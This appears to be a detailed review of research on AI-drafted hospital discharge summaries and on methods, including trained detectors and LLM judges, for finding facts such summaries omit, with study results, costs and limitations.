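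In their commentary on the study, *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, Subramanian and Rosner (2025) suggest that the limit of 10 minutes with an unfamiliar patient's chart may have been too short to detect subtle errors. To test automation bias directly, researchers could plant the same errors in texts labelled as a colleague's and as a model's, then compare how many errors the doctors corrected in each.

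NYU Langone has since had Epic link each fact in a draft to the note it came from, so doctors can quickly check a doubtful statement. The links don't help doctors find missing facts, and a doctor who has confirmed ten statements in a row may feel that the draft is complete.

### MedAgentBrief: draft, refine, check

A team at Stanford built a tool of its own, MedAgentBrief, partly to reduce errors before a doctor sees the text. Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, describe three steps:

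1. The model writes a first draft from the admission note and the last progress note only.
2. It goes through the remaining notes in date order. From each one it adds what it judges important and attaches a tag naming the note.
3. It checks the summary for statements that the notes do not support, and the software then turns the tags into links.

The invented woman with pneumonia from the discussion of hospital courses shows what each step can do. The first draft, based on Monday's and Friday's notes, would list apixaban as a drug she takes and omit the lung nodule. In the second step, the model could add the nodule from Tuesday's note if it recognises that the finding matters, and it could find in Wednesday's note that another doctor stopped the apixaban in May. If it misses either one, the third step will not correct the mistake. Four notes support "takes apixaban", so that statement would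 pass the check, and the check does not look for missing facts.

Grolleau and colleagues tested the method on 30 Stanford hospital stays. For each patient, senior doctors picked three key facts from the original discharge summary, such as a new diagnosis or an appointment to remove a small skin cancer. Ten language models then voted on whether each fact appeared in the new summary. GPT-4o's summaries included 48% of the key facts with a single prompt and 65% with the three steps. The three steps improved every model tested but cost more per patient. Every system omitted key facts more often than it contradicted them.

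The team then tried the tool in practice, with the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro, and published the results in May 2026 in *Physician-Reported Safety Outcomes*. From August 1 to October 11, 2025, the software wrote a new draft every night for each patient on one general medicine unit and emailed it to the doctor in charge. The unit's eleven senior hospital doctors used the AI text in 219 of 384 discharge summaries (57%). They gave feedback on 100 drafts, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2.

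The published counts of potential harm do not agree. Stanford's news story *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* reports 88 summaries with no potential for harm, 21 with potential for mild harm and one with potential for moderate harm, 110 in total. The team's conference abstract, *MedAgentBrief*, has the full breakdown.

| Harm if nobody had edited the draft | Summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 88 |
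| Mild, unlikely | 9 |
| Mild, likely | 1 |
| Mild, extremely likely | 1 |
| Moderate, likely | 1 |

These add up to 100, and the journal abstract gives the 88 as 88.0%, so the denominator is 100 and the number with potential for mild harm is 11. The news story's 21 is probably an error.

The one draft rated likely to cause moderate harm recorded that the patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It did not mention that the patient had already completed a nine-day course, or that the tablets were a preventive treatment for an unrelated condition, so a reader could have concluded that the infection still needed treating. Two independent reviewers later decided that the draft posed no risk.

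### Does a hallucination check leave omissions behind?

Like the software that checked ChatEHR's summaries, MedAgentBrief's third step checks only what a summary contains. It could cause an omission by deleting a true statement whose source it failed to find. The errors that remain are likely to be omissions and subtle inaccuracies. All of the antibiotic draft's statements about the change to tablets could have been true and properly linked.

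The pilot did not test a version without the check, so it cannot show how much of the imbalance the check caused. Recent models fabricate little even when they write straight from the notes. In the study of poisoning patients in Hubei, GPT-5.1 made six omissions for every fabrication. The check may have lowered the 2% figure for fabrications, but omissions, at 25%, need a different remedy.

According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), many of the omitted items were events that happened after the overnight draft, or laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes. No model could have included those. Others were in the notes, but the model did not identify them as important. TechTarget quotes the paper's grouping of the missing content: discharge plans for stable long-term conditions, uncertainty between competing diagnoses, and details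 that the draft mentioned but did not stress enough. The last group hardly counts as omission under a strict definition, so a stricter count might have been below 25.

The sample, however, could have made the measured omission rate too low. The doctors commented on 88 of the 219 drafts they used but only 12 of the 165 they did not use. If they ignored some drafts because too much was missing, the true omission rate is higher. But these reviewers were treating the patients, so they could notice a missing fact without reading the whole chart, an advantage that few other evaluations of discharge summaries have had.

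The AI draft sometimes included information the doctor did not have. April Liang, a hospital doctor and one of the paper's authors, told Stanford that the tool was most useful for patients with long stays whom she met shortly before discharge. In one case the draft mentioned an anaemia that was not central to the stay but that the patient's family doctor needed to know about.

Doctors believed they saved more than ten minutes per summary, but the record system's logs showed a saving of three minutes at best, which was not statistically significant. Among ten doctors, the average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale of 0 to 4, but there was no comparison group. Stanford used the tool for six more months and switched it off in April 2026, before its record supplier introduced a similar one.

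### The London study

Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues published *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries* in *JAMA Network Open*, and news reports in November 2026 described the study as a win for AI. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* gives the journal as *JMIR AI*, but the team's paper there covers the tool's earlier development.

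The study used 1,294 stays at five London hospitals, with a median length of three days. Twelve doctors who routinely write discharge summaries judged one summary for each stay, without knowing whether a doctor or GPT-4o mini had written it. According to Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, doctors wrote 649 of the summaries and the model wrote 645, the stays dated from September 2022 to September 2023, and the reviewers had the full records.

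| | AI drafts | Doctors' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to sign with minor changes or none | 92% | 70% |
| Harm score of 3 or more, clinical summary | 26.2% | 45.1% |
| Harm score of 3 or more, plan and requested actions | 26.8% | 51.5% |

The harm scores don't separate missing information from incorrect information, so they can't be used to work out how many of the problems were omissions. The reviewers rejected about 8% of the drafts but gave 26.2% a harm score of 3 or more for the clinical summary, so they must have approved at least 18% of all drafts despite such a score. They may have counted adding a missing fact as a minor change, in which case a doctor who signed the draft without making that change would have sent out an incomplete summary.

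To adapt their tool to the task, Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues watched resident doctors write discharge summaries and noted which documents they opened (*Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, 2026). They gave the model those documents, such as admission notes, ward round notes, specialists' reviews and operation notes, and excluded some nursing notes and other entries that the residents considered less useful. The residents also helped write the prompt, which followed British national standards for the content of discharge summaries.

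The residents would not have signed 20 of 43 summaries in the first round and 7 of 39 in the second. Part of that improvement came from a new answer in the second round, "yes, with minor changes". On nine new cases, they rejected one summary and accepted eight, five of which needed minor changes. The 92% in the later study also includes drafts that needed a doctor's correction.

### Why the results differ

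| | Length of drafts against doctors' text | Edited before rating | What reviewers could check against | Completeness of drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groningen | 39% shorter | No | The other letter | Lower than doctors' |
| NYU Langone | 25% longer before editing | Yes, for 3 minutes | The chart, for 10 minutes | Higher than doctors' |
| Stanford pilot | Not compared | No | Their own care of the patient | Omissions in 25 of 100 |
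| London | Not reported | No | The full record | Higher than doctors' |

Differences in length account for much of the disagreement about completeness. Reviewers found the drafts less complete than the doctors' text when they were shorter and more complete when they were longer. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), a San Francisco study, covered 100 stays of three to six days. Its drafts also equalled the doctors' text in overall quality but were more concise and less comprehensive, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal. A hospital can change the length of drafts through the prompt. The Groningen tool had a general instruction to omit routine details, while the New York team spent six weeks refining a prompt to match its own standard, with completeness as one of the four aims.

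The systems also drafted from different material. Groningen's model had no separate access to test results, and Stanford's had nothing written after midnight. New York's final draft relied on text that two models had already condensed. A better model would not have fixed the first two problems. All these systems used models that are now at least a generation old, so newer ones would probably do better at judging what is important and keeping events in order.

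Editing can raise or lower a draft's ratings. In the Seoul emergency department that Song and colleagues studied, doctors' edits lowered the completeness of the drafts from 4.34 to 4.23 out of 5, according to JUCM, perhaps because the doctors cut details they thought unnecessary. The edited notes were still more complete than those doctors wrote from scratch, which scored 4.03. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small randomised trial with simulated cases, edited drafts scored best overall and unedited drafts scored worst on most measures of quality. Ratings of raw drafts, as in Groningen and London, therefore do not measure the quality of what patients' family doctors would receive.

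Groningen and London differed most in how reviewers rated the doctors' own summaries. Counting each reviewer separately, Groningen's reviewers trusted 98% of them, while London's would have signed 70% with minor changes or none. For the AI drafts, the figures were close, at 91% in Groningen and 92% in London. The two groups of reviewers were not asked identical questions.

The London doctors may have written worse summaries than the Groningen doctors. Older reviews found that discharge summaries often lacked test results or follow-up plans, and such gaps probably vary between hospitals. The Groningen sample included only finished letters, from fewer than a third of that week's discharges, and these may have been the better ones. But only the London reviewers had the full records, so some of the 98% may reflect gaps in the doctors' letters that the Groningen reviewers could not see.

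## Learning from past summaries which facts matter

Software that looks for omissions in a discharge summary needs a list of the facts that belong there. Nobody writes such a list for each patient, but hospitals keep decades of summaries in which doctors chose what to include. *OmitEHR*, which a Stanford team published in November 2026, learns from those choices to predict what a doctor would include for a new patient, then checks whether an AI-written summary contains it. Other detectors, such as MED-OMIT and the one Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *CARE*, use a language model to judge each fact's importance from scratch for every record.

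### From old summaries to training labels

The Stanford team took 5,000 internal medicine stays of more than 24 hours at one academic medical centre and collected every note from each stay except the discharge summary. They used the hospital course, which a clinician had written before language models were in wide use, as the record of what that clinician chose to include. Software removed template text and split the notes into 2.9 million sentences, about 580 per stay. The team used sentences rather than single facts extracted by a language model because extraction can drop or alter clinical details.

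GPT-5-mini then compared each sentence with the clinician's hospital course and gave it one of three labels. In the examples below, the hospital course attributes a patient's symptoms to a flare of bronchiectasis (permanently widened airways), pneumonia or a virus.

| Label | Meaning | Example from the notes | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, absent | Supports no claim in the hospital course | All other body systems reviewed and normal | 63.5% |
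| 1, indirectly reflected | Supports a claim but adds a detail the hospital course lacks | Long-standing bronchiectasis, three days of worsening breathlessness | 30.5% |
| 2, directly stated | Gives the same fact, in the same or other words | The same three possible causes | 5.9% |

The notes from an average stay contain about 34 sentences that the hospital course states directly, among some 550 others, or about 6%. The later Columbia data gave almost the same figure for medical concepts, with 5.7% reaching the clinician's summary. The Stanford figure counts sentences rather than distinct facts, so a diagnosis that clinicians pasted into six notes counts six times.

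The team trained a model on 3,500 of the stays, used 750 to choose the best version and kept 750 for testing, with no patient in more than one group. They counted both label 1 and label 2 as salient. BioClinRoBERTa, a small language model for clinical text, converts each sentence into a list of numbers. The software adds details such as the sentence's length, its position in the note and the stay, how often it recurs, and the note's title. A second network then processes up to 1,024 sentences of the stay together, so each sentence's score can depend on the others. The score estimates the probability that a clinician would include the sentence's content in a summary.

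### From scores to candidate omissions

For a new patient, the software scores every sentence in the notes and keeps the K highest, after removing exact duplicates. The team set K to 100. A language model then labels each of these sentences against the AI-written summary, using the same scale from 0 to 2. The sentences with label 0 are the candidate omissions:

O(B) = TopK(S; f) ∩ {s ∈ S : c(s, B) = 0}

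S is the set of sentences in the notes, B is the AI-written summary, f is the predicted salience, and c(s, B) is the label for how well B covers sentence s.

Suppose K is 4 and the AI summary for the invented woman with pneumonia is "Treated for pneumonia, discharged on tablets. Metoprolol started for fast atrial fibrillation." The scores in this example are also invented.

| Sentence in the notes | Salience | Coverage | Result |
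|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, improved, switch to tablets | 0.92 | 2 | In the summary |
| Atrial fibrillation with fast heart rate, start metoprolol | 0.85 | 2 | In the summary |
| Apixaban stopped in May after a stomach bleed | 0.71 | 0 | Flagged |
| 9 mm nodule in left lung, repeat CT in three months | 0.58 | 0 | Flagged |
| Crackles at right lung base | 0.40 | Not checked | Ignored |

The software flags the stomach bleed and the nodule. It would miss the nodule if K were 3 or if the model had scored the nodule below the crackles.

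The coverage check can also miss problems. If the AI summary had included "takes apixaban", the language model might have given the cardiologist's sentence label 1, because the instructions allow that label when a source sentence differs in time from a related claim. The software flags only label 0, so the contradiction would go unflagged. Missing details, such as how doctors removed a breathing tube, would go unflagged in the same way.

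A limit of 100 sentences is also tight for a real stay. The test stays averaged 595 sentences, about 220 of them labelled salient, so even a perfect ranking would leave more than half of the salient sentences in an average stay unchecked. Many of the 220 probably repeat one another in different words, which makes the limit less of a problem.

### What predicts inclusion

The team compared the model with simpler ways of ranking sentences. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen salient sentence ranks above a randomly chosen non-salient one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

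| Ranking by | AUROC | Salient sentences found in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition in the notes | 0.506 | 29.2% |
| Position in the record | 0.537 | 31.3% |
| Sentence length | 0.593 | 36.0% |
| Wording alone | 0.767 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5-mini's judgement of importance | 0.806 | 51.9% |
| OmitEHR, each sentence separately | 0.825 | 51.9% |
| OmitEHR, in the context of the stay | 0.828 | 52.2% |

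Repetition had no predictive value, consistent with LexRank's poor result on the Columbia notes. Wording predicted much more. Context added only 0.003, a statistically significant but tiny gain. The model therefore seems to learn mainly what sort of sentence clinicians put in a hospital course, and much less how what else happened to a patient affects which sentences matter. It could miss a routine-looking sentence that matters only for a particular patient, such as one recording a normal temperature in someone with an infection.

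OmitEHR's narrow lead over GPT-5-mini is weaker evidence than it appears, because GPT-5-mini also wrote the labels used to score both methods. Clinicians labelled 300 of the test sentences, and against their labels GPT-5-mini's judgement had a higher AUROC than OmitEHR (0.857 against 0.820), although the difference was not significant. OmitEHR did better when the target was only the directly stated sentences (0.846 against 0.691 on the clinicians' labels), but there were so few of these that the difference was not significant either. OmitEHR did significantly better on another measure, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking.

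GPT-5-mini also had less information. It scored 20 sentences at a time, and the only other text it received was the first 40,000 characters of the stay's notes, which for a long stay might not cover how the illness ended. It is a small model from 2025, and a stronger current model might score importance better.

### The review of 25 stays

In the more direct test, clinicians judged whether the flagged sentences were real omissions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote hospital courses for 25 stays, and the team ran both OmitEHR and an all-LLM pipeline on each hospital course. The all-LLM pipeline used GPT-5-mini to score sentences for importance, and both pipelines used Gemini for the coverage checks. In a blinded review, two board-certified clinicians independently judged the ten highest-ranked candidates from each pipeline, with the notes and the summary at hand.

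| | OmitEHR | All-LLM pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates reviewed | 250 | 250 |
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 (56.4%) | 83 (33.2%) |
| Confirmed by both | 71 (28.4%) | 17 (6.8%) |
| Stays with an omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

OmitEHR's large lead over the all-LLM pipeline came from candidates ranked below the first. At least one clinician confirmed the top-ranked candidate in 12 of 25 stays for OmitEHR and 13 of 25 for the all-LLM pipeline, so a doctor who read only the first warning would gain nothing from OmitEHR's trained model.

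The review also shows that Gemini's summaries left out information clinicians wanted, with an average of 5.6 omissions per summary confirmed by at least one clinician and 2.8 confirmed by both. These averages could overstate the number of missing facts. The software removes only identical sentences, so two differently worded sentences about the same missing fact can count as two omissions. Another model was also instructed to explain briefly what each candidate sentence added to the summary, without giving a verdict. Such an explanation could still make a trivial sentence look more important. The team included no decoy sentences to measure how readily the reviewers confirmed omissions.

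The numbers could equally be too low, because the reviewers judged only ten candidates per summary and the coverage check had found about 25. The review measured what share of the flagged sentences were real omissions, not what share of all omissions the software flagged. To measure the second share, clinicians would have to read about 580 sentences per stay.

OmitEHR costs less than the all-LLM pipeline, but the saving is less than a dollar per summary. Checking one summary with OmitEHR took 17.7 seconds and cost $0.03 when GPT-5-mini did the coverage checks, and took 19.5 seconds and cost $0.13 with Gemini. Having the same model score every sentence as well took 1.6 to 1.7 times as long and cost 5.6 to 6.7 times as much, or about $0.16 with GPT-5-mini and $0.87 with Gemini. In the mixed arrangement that the clinicians reviewed, the all-LLM pipeline cost about twice as much as OmitEHR ($0.26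 against $0.13). A hospital with 40,000 discharges a year would save roughly $5,000 a year by using OmitEHR if both pipelines used GPT-5-mini throughout, or $29,000 with Gemini.

The saving grows with the length of the record, because OmitEHR always sends 100 sentences to the language model. A hospital that redrafts every patient's summary each night, as Stanford did in its pilot, would save on every draft. Labelling the 5,000 stays for training and testing was a one-time cost of $678.

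### How far "important" has one answer

The two clinicians confirmed 141 of OmitEHR's candidate omissions between them, but they agreed on only 71. For the other half, one thought the missing sentence mattered and the other did not. One reviewer confirmed 117 candidates and the other 95. If they had confirmed candidates at random at those rates, they would have agreed on about 44, so they shared some idea of importance, but their kappa was only 0.43. For the all-LLM pipeline's candidates, it was 0.18. Reviewers usually rejected candidates because they were unimportant, and much less often because the summary already covered them.

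The clinicians agreed better when asked only whether a sentence's content appeared in the hospital course, and not whether it was important. Two internal medicine clinicians labelled the 300 sentences this way to check GPT-5-mini's training labels. Their kappa was 0.647, and GPT-5-mini's agreement with each of them was 0.454 and 0.414. The two clinicians had both texts but still disagreed on 57 of the 300 sentences. Of those disagreements, 33 were between "absent" and "indirectly reflected", the distinction the main model uses to define a salient sentence.

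GPT-5-mini's lower agreement does not mean it was usually wrong when it disagreed with the clinicians. In 58 cases, both clinicians agreed on a label that differed from the model's. A third annotator, who did not know the earlier labels, sided with the model in 26 of them. Some sentences have no clear label, so training on millions of sentences adds noise to the scores however good the labeller is.

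This kind of disagreement also occurs outside medicine. In *Not Worth Mentioning?* (2026), a pilot study of other kinds of text, annotators agreed only moderately on which statements were salient, partly because a text often mentions the same thing several times and each annotator had picked a different mention. Agreement rose noticeably when the researchers treated these duplicates as interchangeable. Clinical notes are full of near-duplicates, so annotators who choose different sentences may sometimes be choosing the same fact.

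A model and a doctor can differ even more than two doctors do. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) split 200 doctors' discharge summaries and the corresponding AI summaries into single facts, then used a language model to check which facts the earlier notes supported. On average, the doctors' summaries contained 32 supported facts and those by Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, contained 34. But the model's summaries covered only 33% of the doctors' supported facts, and the doctors' covered 48% of the model's. A fact counted as covered only if the other summary included every detail of it, so the true overlap is probably larger. Even so, the doctors and the model largely chose different facts from the same notes. Some of the model's extra facts may have been useful, but this comparison does not show which.

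In *MedPAIR*, Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) studied relevance using exam-style questions with one right answer, where it should be easier to define. They had 36 physician trainees answer questions about patient cases and mark which sentences mattered to the answer, then compared those marks with results from four models on 1,300 questions. GPT-4o labelled the sentences directly, while for three open models the researchers estimated which sentences had most influenced the model's answer. Agreement with the trainees ranged from 45% for Qwen-72B to 66% for Llama-70B. A common error was giving weight to an extreme laboratory value that was irrelevant to the question.

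These results fit the Stanford team's case against asking a model what matters, but they don't settle it, because the readers were trainees, the cases were written for exams, and the models are now old. A model's choices could also differ from the trainees' without being worse. GPT-4o answered more questions correctly after the researchers removed the sentences that trainees had found unimportant. On three of the four question sets, it improved about as much when they removed the sentences it had called unimportant itself. On the fourth, the trainees' choices helped far more.

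### Notes that clinicians opened

Past summaries record which facts their writers chose to include. Some evidence of what readers wanted comes from audit logs, which systems keep automatically to show who opened or changed what and when.

Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptualizing Machine Learning for Dynamic Information Retrieval of Electronic Health Record Notes*, used logs from 6,514 emergency visits to one US hospital. Clinicians opened about eight old notes per visit. Given the patient's complaint, the text written so far and details of each old note, a simple statistical model predicted which ones a clinician would open next with an AUROC of 0.963. Jiang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning to predict notes for chart review in the oncology setting*, repeated the approach for 1,800 cancer patients, whose clinicians had opened about 4% of the available notes. The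 AUROC was 0.937, and the clinician had opened about half of the model's top ten suggestions.

High scores like these partly reflect clinicians' reading habits. In the oncology study, the model reached 0.930 without the text of the notes, using details such as their date, type and clinical service. Clinicians tended to open recent notes and those by surgeons, and opened nurses' notes less often. A model trained on the logs will keep suggesting the same kinds of notes, whatever the unopened ones contain. A symptom that only a nurse recorded would remain unseen, and the next set of logs would show the same reading pattern.

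A log also doesn't show whether a note was useful or the doctor just opened, skimmed and closed it. It identifies whole notes, whereas *OmitEHR*'s labels identify sentences. In *Clinical Audit Logs as Multi-Axial Traces of Care Delivery*, Eberhard, Apathy and Johnson (2026) give the example of an emergency doctor who opens a scan result six minutes after a stroke alert. The entry could record a diagnostic step, a shift of attention from another patient, or one of several colleagues' overlapping visits to the same chart, and only the surrounding entries can show which. The researchers warn that a model trained on logs can reproduce the effects of a hospital's shortages and biases along with its good practice.

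Unlike past summaries, the logs can also show which notes each specialty reads. In the emergency study, the emergency resident seeing a patient with hip pain read only the latest orthopaedic note. An orthopaedic resident later read that note, older ones, and notes by hospital doctors, nurses and the patient's primary care team. In the oncology study, two clinicians reviewed 50 suggested notes for five patients. One found 39 relevant and the other 34. For one patient, one clinician thought each of a series of cardiology notes added something, and the other thought they were repetitive. An omission detector could use such logs to set a different standard of importance for each specialty. The Stanford team proposes adapting its model to the reader's role and question, but has not yet done so.

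### Flaws in the choices a model learns from

*OmitEHR* relies on clinicians having included what was important, but their summaries can leave out important facts and include ones readers do not need. In *CareTransition-Audit*, Dasula, Desikan and colleagues (2026) had a clinician check 50 past discharge summaries against 46 questions, and the summaries were 79.0% complete on average. In *Quality of discharge summaries prepared by first year internal medicine residents*, family doctors rated the account of the hospital stay as inadequate in 9.2% of summaries and excessive in 15.4%.

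Random omissions in past summaries lower the model's scores for important facts without much changing how sentences rank. Suppose a type of fact is always important, but busy doctors forget it at random three times in ten. The model will learn to score such sentences at about 0.7 instead of the ideal 1, but they will still rank above a routine sentence that doctors include one time in five. Omissions that most doctors make do more harm. If hospital doctors rarely mention an incidental lung nodule or a mood symptom from a nurse's note, the model will learn that such sentences do not belong in a summary and will rank them too low for anyone to check. The software would then miss the same facts that doctors most often leave out.

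In *Primary Care Physicians' Perspectives on High-Quality Discharge Summaries*, 20 primary care doctors in California said in interviews that discharge summaries often reflect the hospital doctor's point of view, and many wished the writers would "imagine you're me!" A model trained on those summaries learns the hospital doctor's idea of what is important. The two reviewers in the Stanford study were not the patients' primary care doctors, so their verdicts do not show whether those doctors would have missed the flagged sentences.

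Past summaries also contain facts that do not come from the notes. Dua and colleagues could trace only 18.8% of the facts in doctors' discharge summaries to earlier notes, and Adams had already found many unsupported facts in hospital courses from the same intensive care data. The traceable share is probably higher for the hospital course alone, because whole discharge summaries include medicines and plans that doctors settle on the last day. A model trained on notes and summaries cannot learn to detect that an AI summary lacks a fact the notes never contained, because there is no source sentence to flag.

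The Stanford team has tested the method on one specialty at one medical centre. Surgical, psychiatric and obstetric stays follow different patterns, and a model that depends mostly on wording may work poorly at a hospital where doctors phrase things differently. Another hospital could train its own version cheaply if it has several thousand old summaries. It would need to choose the years carefully, because summaries that doctors signed after lightly editing an AI draft would teach the model that whatever the draft left out was unimportant.

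## Whether people and models notice a missing fact

A hospital that lacks the thousands of old summaries needed to train a detector such as *OmitEHR* can try a simpler check, which is to give a language model the source and the draft and ask whether anything is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested how well LLM judges answer that question. The judges usually recognised a note with a false statement but did little better than chance when a fact was missing.

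The study used clinical notes drafted from consultation transcripts, not chart summaries. A transcript records one conversation, so it contains no text copied from earlier days and no disagreement between authors. Most of its clinical facts also belong in the note, whereas a chart summary has to leave most facts out. So a judge that misses omissions in consultation notes will probably do no better on chart summaries.

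### Notes that lack one known fact

To test whether a person or model notices a missing fact, researchers need notes known to lack that fact. They could identify missing facts by comparing a note with one that a clinician wrote about the same consultation, and two public collections of simulated consultations include clinicians' notes. Fox and colleagues had language models check 98 of these clinicians' notes against the transcripts. The models found at least one discrepancy that mattered in every note, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

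In the first collection, 56% of all discrepancies, including minor ones, were missing facts. Others were errors or omitted the speaker's uncertainty, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. If these notes were the answer key, a judge that correctly reported a missing fact would be marked wrong whenever the clinician had left it out too. The audit does not show that all 98 notes were unsafe, because it was stricter than daily practice, where a concise note can reasonably omit some of what a patient said.

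The researchers therefore built the answer key from the transcripts. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing the note, and other models checked the list. Models then repaired the clinician's note to cover the listed facts. The benchmark pairs each repaired note with a copy that contains one error. In 298 of the 500 pairs, the copy lacks a fact, and in the other 202 it contains an added or altered one.

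Facts were hard to remove because clinical notes often state the same fact more than once. About 32% of the facts in the clean notes, and about half of the critical ones, appeared in more than one place. When the researchers tried to delete every trace of a fact, a panel of models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts. Most of the others failed because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally. The researchers also built pairs in which they deliberately left a fragment or a full restatement of the fact.

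### What the judges noticed

The main test used eight versions of a judge, all running on the same GPT model. They differed in whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether the software asked it once or eight times. For each pair of notes, the researchers recorded whether the judge rated the flawed note below the clean one, counting a tie as half, so guessing would average 0.5.

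| Judge | Fact added or altered | Fact removed |
|---|---|---|
| Eight versions, GPT model | 0.79–0.94 | 0.50–0.63 |
| Two of those versions, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.95–0.96 | 0.55–0.68 |

In practice, a judge has only one note and no clean version to compare it with. Under those conditions, the GPT version that did best on omissions flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean notes, a difference that chance could explain. Versions that judged completeness yes or no flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission, but also about 32% of the clean ones.

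Model judges probably struggle with omissions for the same reason human reviewers do. They can check a false statement against the source, but a missing fact gives them nothing to check. Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, a 2025 test outside medicine that gave models both an original text and an edited copy. Even with both texts, the models' scores were on average 57% lower for deletions than for insertions.

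Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. A judge that the researchers' company uses in production had the line "omissions are NOT errors" in its instructions. Deleting the line lowered its paired result for omissions from 0.518 to 0.505, and telling it to report omissions raised the result to 0.556. An automated search for better prompts produced gains, but they disappeared on consultations that the search had not used.

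More reasoning helped. The judges in the main test answered without a reasoning step, which reduces the computation needed for routine checks. With a large reasoning budget, one version's result for omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67 on a subset of the pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did better on single notes, flagging about 20% of those with an omission and 2% of the clean ones. Newer models may do better still, so the near-chance results are not a fixed limit. But after either change, judges were still much better at finding added content than missing content.

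### A separate question for each fact

The best remedy was to replace "Is anything missing?" with a question about each fact, such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that does this in three steps:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
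3. A judge decides whether each fact is fully, partly or not at all in the note. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The automatic prompt search had found much the same method. Its best early prompt told the judge to list the transcript's facts and then look for each one in the note, all in a single call. This worked only when the judge had enough room to reason. The software then flagged any note that scored below 10 out of 10.

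| | Three-step pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| Content of the warning | The missing fact and its grade | A score |

Both methods still miss most omissions. The single prompt finds more of them at about a tenth of the price, but a doctor who sees a score of 9 has to reread the whole note, whereas the pipeline's warnings show the doctor what to look for.

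The pipeline's rule about critical facts matters as much as its list. An average across all the facts would hide most omissions, because one missing fact among 38 lowers it by less than three percentage points. At the same false-alarm rate, the rule caught 2.7 times as many flawed notes as a threshold on the average did. Asking for a separate answer on each fact also matters more than the list itself. An ordinary judge given the list but asked for one overall score improved its paired result only from 0.57 to 0.63. With a separate answer for each fact, the result was 0.79.

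The rule depends on a model's judgment of which facts are critical. Two models that graded facts without written criteria agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (kappa 0.18). Two models given written criteria reached 0.66, but the models and facts differed between the tests. A physician on the research team graded ten of the facts that had triggered warnings. The physician considered one of them critical at first and six after reading the model's reasons, but thought all ten were clinically material.

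The pipeline could have had an unfair advantage, because it finds omissions with much the same method the researchers used to build the benchmark. Another fact-by-fact method, with different prompts, told the twins apart about as well, which is some evidence against this. The physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. This is encouraging, but the physician was one of the paper's authors.

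The pipeline is also weak at finding false statements, because an invented fact does not remove any item from the list. Its paired result for added or altered content was 0.66, far below the ordinary judges' results, while the single prompt's was 0.98. The pipeline would need a second check for hallucinations.

Both methods flagged many more of the notes from three commercial products. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those in which an earlier audit had found no errors, while the single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. After the researchers reset its threshold for these notes, the single prompt flagged 32.2% and 5.2%.

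About 15% of the notes in the full collection had a verified omission. At the reset threshold, a hospital checking 1,000 such notes would catch roughly 50 of the 154 with an omission and raise about 44 false alarms, some of which could be real omissions that the audit missed.

### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Neither method worked when the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. The table groups the 293 omissions in the main test by what remained of the fact.

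| What remained | Notes | Best ordinary judge (paired result) | Flagged by the single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | 0.69 | 53% |
| A fragment | 86 | 0.61 | 28% |
| A full restatement | 57 | 0.53 | 7% |

The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes with a full restatement, and the single prompt flagged them about as often as clean notes. This is partly reasonable, since a reader who finishes the note will usually still find the fact. But in 55 of the 61 restatements in the whole benchmark, the surviving mention was under a different heading.

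Suppose a note records under "Plan" that the doctor avoided penicillin because of an allergy, but the allergy section is empty. A judge that checks whether the allergy is in the note will find it, but a pharmacist who reads only the allergy section will miss it. Doctors and nurses in the Montreal intensive care unit often read only the conclusion of a note, so where a fact appears can determine whether anyone sees it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they have not tested this.

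### Deciding which missing facts matter

Checking a summary against a list of facts is harder for a chart than for a transcript. Clinicians at Columbia left out about nine in ten of the medical concepts in the notes from a hospital stay. A checker that looked for every concept would raise more than 200 unnecessary warnings for an average summary, so it needs a good way to grade importance. It also has to identify which facts are current. If its list includes "takes apixaban" from a copied note, it will flag a summary that correctly leaves the drug out. The pipeline has no step for choosing between conflicting statements, which are rare in a single transcript.

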